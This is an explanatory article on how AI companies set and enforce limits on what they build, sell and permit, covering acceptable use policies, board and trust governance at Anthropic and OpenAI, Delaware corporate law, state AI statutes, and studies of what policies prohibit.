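# How companies set limits on the AI they build, sell and enable, and whether the limits hold

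## What a company limit on AI is and who can set it

A company limit on artificial intelligence is a rule a firm sets for itself against building certain AI systems, selling to certain customers, or allowing certain uses of its products. Language model developers, cloud providers and makers of police equipment all have such rules. Many of the rules only repeat the law, but the interesting ones forbid something lawful that a customer would pay for. The firmest of these are red lines, which cover uses or products that a company says it will refuse at any price.

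Governments have mostly left the content of these rules to the companies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their rules for users but does not require them to enforce those rules, whereas Chinese guidance lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit. Outside China, anyone who wants to know which uses of a model are prohibited therefore has to start with the seller's own documents, which the seller can usually change.

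### Building, selling and using

In 2019 Axon, a leading maker of police body cameras, set a limit on what it builds by agreeing not to develop products that match faces. Its independent ethics board had spent a year on the question and concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

Microsoft limits whom it serves. It bars police departments in the United States from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, for any face recognition, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported. OpenAI's usage policy restricts what customers do. No customer may use its services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and national security or law enforcement work needs OpenAI's review and approval.

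These limits differ in how much the company has to know to keep them. A company that promises not to build something only has to watch its own engineers. A company that promises not to sell to police has to know who its buyers are, which is harder when it sells through resellers. A company that limits how its product is used has to know what others do with it, often for years and on computers the company doesn't own.

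A promise not to build is no more permanent than other promises. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on body cameras with Axon (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). The Associated Press reported that the watch list held about 7,000 people.

### The forms a limit takes

A limit can take six forms. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, where a stronger limit is one the company would find harder to reverse.

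| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | Executives or the board, at any time | Nobody directly; staff, customers and the press can complain | Rarely, because the wording is too broad |
| Internal standard | The executives or office that maintain it | Managers and reviewers inside the company | Only through leaks or the company's own reports |
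| Acceptable use policy | The provider alone | The provider, by warning, restricting or suspending a customer | They can read the rule but seldom see the use |
| Negotiated contract term | Both parties together | Either party, in court if necessary | Seldom, because most contracts are confidential |
| Technical restriction | The provider's engineers, on executives' orders | The provider, by running filters or leaving a function out | Partly, by testing the product |
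| Charter provision | Directors and shareholders, by formal vote | Directors and shareholders, in court | They can see an amendment; a breach is hard to show |

A published principle binds nobody until someone writes it into another document, such as terms of service. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had insisted on this for more than two decades (Smith, 2025). Microsoft could enforce this principle against a customer because its standard terms of service contain the same prohibition.

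An internal standard is addressed to employees. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central team, defines a list of "restricted uses" and updates it periodically, according to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft can also replace the whole standard, and recently did. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the redesign, in which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part.

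Some companies publish their internal standards. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model that has them. Publishing a standard can allow an outside body to enforce it. California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, points out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

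An acceptable use policy lists a provider's use restrictions, which are rules that forbid particular uses or set conditions on them. The policy binds customers through a contract or licence. A model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model, may also list "out-of-scope" uses, but nobody can enforce those. Klyman found that developers write acceptable use policies without input from users. Developers can also change them without it. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line from its policy that had prohibited "military and warfare" uses.

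A company needs the customer's agreement to change a negotiated contract term, so the term is a firmer commitment than a policy. But it may well allow more uses than the policy does. Corporate customers can negotiate more permissive terms than the public gets, and a government may insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, even uses the company's own policy prohibits.

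Technical restrictions do not depend on the customer's honesty. The company can leave a function out of the product, or it can run safeguards such as filters, monitoring and account suspension. Users get around the filters by rewording requests or training the model further. The developer can run few of these safeguards on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

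A limit written into a company's charter is the hardest kind to change and usually the vaguest. In a public benefit corporation, for example, directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose stated in the charter. A sales manager cannot tell from a purpose such as "the benefit of humanity" whether to sign a contract with a police force.

### Who does what inside the company

The board approves the most important limits, and directors have a legal duty to set up and monitor a system that reports serious risks and violations to them. The chief executive runs the business within those limits and usually decides the hard cases. An internal review committee examines proposed products, sales and uses, and can approve them, attach conditions or refuse them. After a sale, the staff who handle misuse investigate reports, warn customers and suspend accounts.

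Banks and most other listed companies organise risk management into "three lines of defence", a model that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapts to AI companies. Product teams earn revenue and manage the risks day to day. Risk, legal and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board.

The paper also lists problems critics have found with the arrangement in other industries. Product teams have had incentives to put profit before risk. Compliance staff sit close to those teams and adopt their attitudes, or lack the expertise to argue with them, and may not realise that they see only what the teams choose to show them. The paper found no good study showing whether the model works.

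The chief executive seems to have much of the say over an AI company's limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks and concluded that most left the chief executive substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board. OpenAI's leaders could decide without the participation of its Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee could review their decisions and the board could reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decisions and shared them with the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Naver, a South Korean company, gave the final decision to its board or the risk management committee. Of the twelve developers, only G42, from the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated management committee for these risks. Seven of the frameworks scored zero for internal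 audit. The study assessed documents, so the companies' practice may be better or worse.

Microsoft has one of the more elaborate structures. A Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with the chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. "Champions" inside the product groups do the daily work, and the programme's leaders regularly brief a committee of the board. Microsoft reports that the council's members are vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. Their involvement probably helps the council's decisions stick, but it also means that people whose divisions would lose revenue because of the limits help to oversee them.

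### One rule, from the boardroom to a suspended account

A hypothetical firm sells software that analyses security camera video. Its board resolves that the firm will not help anyone identify people in crowds.

A board that passes a resolution limiting the company's AI can repeal it at its next meeting, and nobody outside the company will notice if the resolution was never published. The resolution is more likely to fail through neglect, because it won't be carried out unless the board names an executive who must report back.

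Next, lawyers have to turn the limit into policy text, and "identify" is hard to define. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* describes three technologies that Axon's ethics board distinguished. Face matching ties a face to a photo in a database, face detection registers that a face is present, and face re-identification picks out the same face every time it reappears. If the firm bans only matching, a customer can still use re-identification to follow one unnamed protester across forty cameras and get the name some other way.

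Microsoft's rule for police outside the United States has a similar problem. Its 2024 text covered real-time face recognition on mobile cameras "in the wild". TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* said this wording seemed to allow fixed cameras and later processing at the station, but called that reading speculation. Biometric Update noted that an earlier version had barred all users from identifying people by their faces.

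A city transport authority now asks for the software to count passengers in its stations. The salesperson, who earns a commission, fills in the review form. If the salesperson describes the software only as a counting tool, the committee may never see the deal, because companies look closely only at deals that meet a trigger. One of Microsoft's triggers is computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assembly. A similar trigger would send this sale to the committee if the salesperson described it fully. The committee might then approve the sale on condition that the firm switches re-identification off. The chief executive, three weeks from the end of a bad quarter, might overrule that condition.

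Then the authority's lawyers send their own standard contract, which includes an "any lawful use" clause. If the firm signs, its own policy has little force. If it refuses, a reseller can still supply the model without the restriction. Platforms that distribute other companies' models have their own use policies, which differ slightly from the developers', and Klyman found little evidence that the platforms enforce the developers' policies.

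Two years later the police ask the authority to search station footage for known activists. If the software runs on the authority's own servers, the firm will almost certainly not find out. A cloud service is easier to monitor, but the firm may have promised its customers not to look.

Microsoft had this difficulty with the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that its reviews had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, and that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers. That August *The Guardian* reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. A second review, which used Microsoft's business records and not the customer's files, found evidence for parts of the story. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information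 that Microsoft could not access.

If the camera firm does find out, it has to cut off a paying customer, perhaps in the middle of a contract, and it may be too late to matter. Microsoft announced in September 2025 that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by Israel's Unit 8200. Israeli military officials told the press that the unit had already backed up its data and that its operations were not damaged, according to Berger's *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the *Guardian* report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

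The officials had good reason to play down the loss, and neither the military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions about the move. Smith gave no figure for the revenue Microsoft gave up, and the company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The episode is therefore better evidence about detection than about how much revenue Microsoft would give up to keep a rule.

### Commercial pressure and the four outcomes

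Commercial pressure is anything that gives a company a financial reason to drop a limit. It can be the revenue lost on a refused sale, a rival's offer to supply what the company will not, investors' demands for growth, or a powerful customer's threats. For instance, an interior ministry might tell the camera firm that it will lose every other government tender unless it cooperates.

Developers sometimes make a limit conditional on what their rivals do. Stelling and colleagues cite a clause in the version of Anthropic's framework they scored, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

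A company has *kept* a limit if it goes on refusing after the refusal has caused it a significant loss. It has *narrowed* the limit if it now allows part of what it used to refuse. For example, a camera firm that refused to let an authority search crowds would narrow its limit by allowing searches for missing children only. A company has *dropped* a limit if it deletes the rule or stops applying it. A limit is *untested* if keeping it has not yet caused the company a significant loss.

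Untested limits are not evidence of strength. Until a government ministry asks a company to cross its limit, a company that would refuse behaves the same as one that would give in. Both are about equally likely to have a clean record, so the record doesn't help tell them apart.

Untested limits may even look better than average, because promises are easy to make when a company is unlikely to have to act on them. Klyman found that open-weight developers list more prohibited uses on average than closed ones, and suggests as one explanation that they often cannot enforce the rules against individual users, so adding a rule creates little extra work. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of 65 criteria, a company that trails the technical frontier had the strongest commitment, and suggest this may be because such companies face less pressure to carry out their commitments.

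A company can also make real sacrifices to keep a limit and still fail to prevent the use, usually because the refused customer gets the same thing from another supplier. If the camera firm refuses and a competitor installs the same function a month later, the passengers are hardly better off, unless the delay or the publicity was worth something. The authority might also build the tool itself or keep running a copy it already has. Checking whether the use stopped therefore means looking at what the customer did next, not just at whether the company kept its limit.

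## What company law and incentives let a board commit to

A board can adopt almost any limit on AI, because company law gives directors wide freedom to turn down money, and they have nearly as much freedom to drop the limit later. Delaware law matters most here, since most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated there.

### Turning down profitable business

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A shareholder who sues because the company refused a contract has to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board never looked at the facts. Otherwise the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise.

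The best-known example is *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team that played no home games at night, and a shareholder sued to make them install floodlights. He argued that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run. An AI company that refuses a surveillance contract has a better case than Wrigley had, since it can point to engineers who would resign and customers who would leave if it accepted.

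Directors of an ordinary company get into legal trouble mainly when they say that profit doesn't matter. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, defended an anti-takeover measure as protecting the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The Delaware judge struck the measure down because the founders had not connected that culture to the value of the company's shares. Boards that set limits on AI are therefore wise to record a business reason, even if they acted for a different one.

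Directors also have less freedom when someone offers to buy the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Twitter in 2022. He argues that its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. After a sale, the buyer can repeal any limits the old board set.

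### What directors have to watch

Directors have a duty to make sure serious risks are reported to them. This oversight duty dates from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Under later rulings, directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. They aren't liable for carelessness alone, and most of these suits fail early.

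Some shareholder suits over poor board oversight succeed. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder showed that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A developer whose only business is AI models seems to be in much the same position as Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) warns that directors may face such suits if AI causes their company financial losses. Directors rarely pay with their own money. Boeing's directors settled a suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

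However, the duty does little to enforce a company's voluntary limits, because it mainly concerns violations of law. Courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks, such as those that led to Citigroup's mortgage losses. A board is probably not liable for ignoring reports that customers are doing lawful things the acceptable use policy forbids. That changes if a statute requires the company to follow its own policy, as a California statute now does for some limits. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even if the fine is small.

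In a law review article on AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen propose that company law require these firms to have a safety committee on the board. The committee would probably help warnings reach the directors, but it would not oblige them to give up a sale.

### Why a board can repeal its own policy

A majority of the board can repeal a policy, even one declared permanent, because Delaware law gives the management of a company to its current directors. Judges also dislike attempts by one board to bind the next. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that would have barred newly elected directors from using one of their powers, though only for six months.

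A limit in the charter is harder to remove. By default, the board must propose an amendment and shareholders must approve it by a majority of all the votes they could cast, and the charter can require more. A company can also bind itself by contract. Since 2024, Delaware's statute has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions without that shareholder's consent. An AI company could in theory sell one share to a human rights group and give the group a veto over police contracts. The veto would last until the group waived it, though the company could still break its agreement with the group and argue about damages.

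Boards can reasonably keep specific red lines out of charters because the wording becomes outdated. A ban on "face recognition" might have seemed clear in 2019 but would now also rule out unlocking a phone by face. So founders who want a lasting commitment have mostly written a broad purpose into the charter and tried to control who interprets it.

### Public benefit status

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

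This status protects directors who want to keep a limit. They can say openly that they are putting the public first, which Craigslist's founders could not safely do, and they can consider more than price when someone offers to buy the company. It does much less to stop directors from dropping a limit. The statute treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it, a test that most decisions to sign a lucrative contract would pass.

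Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a model who owns no shares cannot. The shareholders need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic was expecting a $1.5 trillion valuation. At that valuation, $2 million would buy about one 750,000th of the company, so many funds would qualify. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an outside audit.

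In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to give up public benefit corporation status by cutting the default vote required from two-thirds of the shares to a simple majority. Ortutay notes that few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

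### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share, Class T, that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan to increase the number of these directors gradually. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the plan tied the increases to dates and to money raised, so the trustees would gain power as investors' stakes grew.

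According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, but only three of those seats were occupied. A director had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, which left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive could break a tie. The trustees elected one another to one-year terms, and the agreement governing the trust was not public.

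Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under a different arrangement. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still credits the trust with the power to appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but Ortutay reports that the trust elects only three by itself. Other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on that committee. KSL reported that Anthropic used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on it.

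If these accounts are right, going public weakened the trust. It could previously appoint a majority of the board alone, but now it needs the founders' cooperation to fill the fourth seat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. loops had found nothing in the earlier charter that let other shareholders do so, though the unpublished trust agreement may have contained such a provision.

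The trust's influence is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a contract the company had signed crossed a red line, they could advise against it or replace some directors, but Gadinis doubts that they could remove a majority.

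The founders' control protects the company's limits from outside investors. Selling more ordinary shares does not dilute their 50.1%, so a hostile fund can't get the limits repealed by buying shares. But this control also makes the limits depend on the wishes of seven people, several of whom run the business. Once most of them have left and their share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take over the board.

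### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI took a different route because it began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of it. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. In return, it gave them written commitments, including those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists among the terms Delaware's attorney general obtained.

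The most unusual undertaking limits what the company's directors may consider when they make safety and security decisions. They may consider only the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, which ordinary public benefit directors have to weigh. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. Its effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Holding back a model that could help someone make a pathogen clearly counts, but directors could plausibly treat a contract for police surveillance as an ordinary commercial matter.

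The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. But Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe to release, so committee members would have to overrule that decision, probably after a launch date had been set.

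Critics worried most about the overlap between the two boards. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that all the foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board, some only as observers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. It seems to have kept that promise. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, observes the company's meetings without a vote.

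The attorneys general kept some power over OpenAI. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes check-ins twice a year with the foundation's directors and every quarter with the company's senior people, plus 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the foundation's rights. If OpenAI breaks the terms, the two states can go to court. The undertakings therefore have an outside enforcer with no shares in the company, which most company promises lack. But attorneys general have other priorities, and voters or governors can replace them.

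| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove directors | The trust, for three seats; shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes, for three; the seventh needs the nominating committee's consent | The foundation, for every seat |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | A majority of the company's board, which the foundation can replace |
| Who outside management can halt a release | The board | The company's board or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
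| Who can sue over the mission | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock after a listing; the two attorneys general, over the undertakings |
| What it takes to change the structure | By default, a board proposal and a majority of votes, plus any separate vote the charter gives the trust or employees | The foundation's agreement and notice to the attorneys general |

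The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. He called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried once, two years earlier, to use its power over the chief executive.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the formal power to do this. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

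Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and that deal might have collapsed. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

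OpenAI's directors had the legal right to decide who ran the company, but they could not make anyone work there. Microsoft supplied the computers and was ready to hire the staff, so the company's most valuable parts could have moved to a competitor within weeks, and no charter provision could have prevented that.

Boards may still be able to keep a limit in place when staff and investors oppose it. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, and the directors barely explained themselves in public. A board that refused a particular contract and gave a clear reason might do better. Employees might even support the refusal, in which case their threat to leave would protect the limit. The undertakings of 2025 could also help a little, since directors under pressure can now say that two attorneys general are watching.

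Few for-profit companies have had a body that can override investors to protect the company's mission, and the record of those bodies is not encouraging. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard paper about them by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that had ever had one. OpenAI's had already broken down once, and Anthropic's was about to face public investors. The third company was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. None of the three cases shows such a body winning a dispute with a lot of money at stake, though three are too few to establish a failure rate.

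### What shareholders can ask for

Ordinary shareholders have a weaker tool, the shareholder proposal. A federal rule lets them put one on the ballot at a listed company's annual meeting, and under thresholds set in 2020, someone who has held as little as $2,000 of stock for three years can do so. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that passes. Companies can also leave out proposals that deal with ordinary business, which sometimes includes choosing products and customers. In November 2025, Securities and Exchange Commission staff said they would stop reviewing most such exclusions for the coming season, which gives companies more room to decide what to leave out.

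In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about face recognition. One, to stop selling it to governments unless the board found that it posed no threat to civil rights, got about 2% of the vote. The other, which only asked for an independent study of the risks, got a little over a quarter. Large funds will sometimes back a request for information, but they seldom vote to give up revenue. At Anthropic, the founders can block any proposal by voting together, because their 50.1% covers shareholder proposals too.

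### When outside law makes a promise binding

Laws against deception can turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company doesn't have to promise not to share customers' data, but if it makes that promise and then shares the data, it has deceived them. A first offence usually leads to an order, with heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

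The Commission is now looking at AI developers' promises. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later in October that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency was still gathering evidence at that point, so the inquiry shows that regulators may test safety claims against practice, but not yet what consequences a false claim would bring.

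Deception law has two weaknesses as a way to enforce red lines. First, a vague promise is hard to break. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, Ortutay notes. Second, a company that announces a change before acting on it has generally deceived nobody about its future conduct, so the law punishes secret breaches much more than open repeals. Politics can also weaken enforcement, because the president appoints the commissioners and a federal department may be the customer that wants the limit removed.

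California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly regulates developers' promises. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. Violations can bring $1 million fines, which only the attorney general can sue for.

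The company still writes the framework and can rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, since journalists and employees can compare the versions, but it doesn't stop a company from weakening a commitment and relying on the new text the next day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The amended act relies on published frameworks instead, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee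 developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both statutes concern catastrophic risks, which California defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither statute covers a company's refusal to help police track protesters.

### What it would take for a rule to hold

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. A company has a rule against signing a contract worth 100 to it. It would lose 60 by breaking the rule, because some staff would resign and some customers would leave. Signing would therefore leave the company 40 better off, and directors who care only about money would break the rule.

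Now suppose that breaking the rule also carries a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 50, which raises the expected cost of signing to 110. The company would lose 10 on average by signing, so it keeps the rule.

The rule holds by a thin margin. Signing pays again if the chance of a penalty drops below 40%. Signing also pays if the customer is a government that can cancel other business worth 30, because refusing then costs 130. And if the company can lawfully repeal the rule before signing, it avoids the penalty and signing costs 60 again.

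Actual fines are also much smaller than the one in the example. If each unit is a million dollars, the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 is one unit, and a 50% chance of paying it adds half a unit to the expected cost. The fines alone can do little to offset the value of a contract of that size. The law's influence has to come from publicity, employees who speak up, and directors' duty not to knowingly break the law.

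Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's undertakings are meant to keep the gain from breaking a rule out of the decision. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so they gain nothing from the 100, and OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard it when they decide questions of safety. Either arrangement could make a rule hold without a penalty, provided that the trustees or directors really get to decide and that staff and investors accept the result.

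Even then the use may go ahead, because a rival may supply the refused customer. If the chance of that is 90%, keeping the rule prevents the use only one time in ten. Without a penalty, the company gives up 40 each time it refuses, or 400 on average for each use it prevents. Directors may reasonably wonder whether that money could do more good elsewhere. That depends partly on whether a refusal changes what rivals do. If it encouraged rivals' employees to object, and the chance of a replacement fell to 60%, giving up the same 40 would prevent the use four times in ten.

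## Studies of what the written policies prohibit

Klyman read the acceptable use policies of 30 AI developers in the spring of 2024. Several companies have since rewritten theirs, so his study is most useful as a baseline.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman looked for binding restrictions in the terms of service of 30 developers. If a developer's terms had none, he checked the licence of its best-known model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Nineteen of the developers were American and three were Chinese. Twelve released their models' weights.

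He then read each policy line by line and built his list of prohibited uses from the policies' own wording. He gave two phrasings the same code only if they were nearly identical, except that he counted different actions involving the same thing as one restriction. For example, he coded a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" as a ban on spam. This produced 127 distinct restrictions.

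| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Disinformation and misinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child sexual abuse material and other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named six. Nine start-ups restricted political content, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

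Twenty-two of the 30 developers protected their own business by barring customers from training other models on their model's output or from building a competing service. That is about three times as many as ruled out weapons.

Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so readers can't tell how often a company applies a rule, or whether it ever has.

### What counting clauses misses

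More policies named disinformation than child sexual abuse. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. But all 30 policies forbid breaking the law. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and most disinformation isn't, so a lawyer drafting a short policy had less need to mention child sexual abuse. Leaving out weapons matters more, because a ban on illegal activity doesn't stop a licensed arms manufacturer from using the model.

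Counts of prohibitions also don't show how strict each rule is. For example, AI21 Labs banned misinformation outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable falsehoods meant to cause harm.

Klyman measures how similar two policies are by the share of the 127 categories on which they agree, including those that neither mentions. The American developer Together named seven prohibited uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute named six. If their lists had nothing in common, they would differ on 13 categories and agree on the other 114, a score of 90%. Klyman reports that the two policies are highly similar, but that may mostly reflect how little either one prohibits.

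Even Klyman's finding that open-weight developers prohibit more uses than closed ones is shaky. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibited uses and closed developers 20, but the numbers varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain the gap. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that closed developers were usually stricter. When they sorted the restrictions by kind of harm, closed developers had more rules on most kinds, including deception and crime. Open developers had about twice as many on high-risk uses such as national security threats, with an average of 2.23 against 1.11. Neumann and Jones also made their own classification of which companies were open and which were closed. Their averages fit a split of 13 open and 17 closed developers, where Klyman had 12 and 18, and in groups this small one company can shift the result.

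A policy can permit more even as it gets longer. Anthropic's latest revision expanded its list of universal prohibitions from 14 sections to 15. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that the revision had dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". It had also removed automatically generated news from the list of high-risk uses, which require human review.

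### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models often put their restrictions in the licence. A behavioural-use licence lets anyone copy and modify the model except for listed purposes, and usually requires anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. McDuff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, estimated that some 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences. They favoured standard wording, because a different list of restrictions for every model confuses users, but thought fields such as medicine might need their own clauses.

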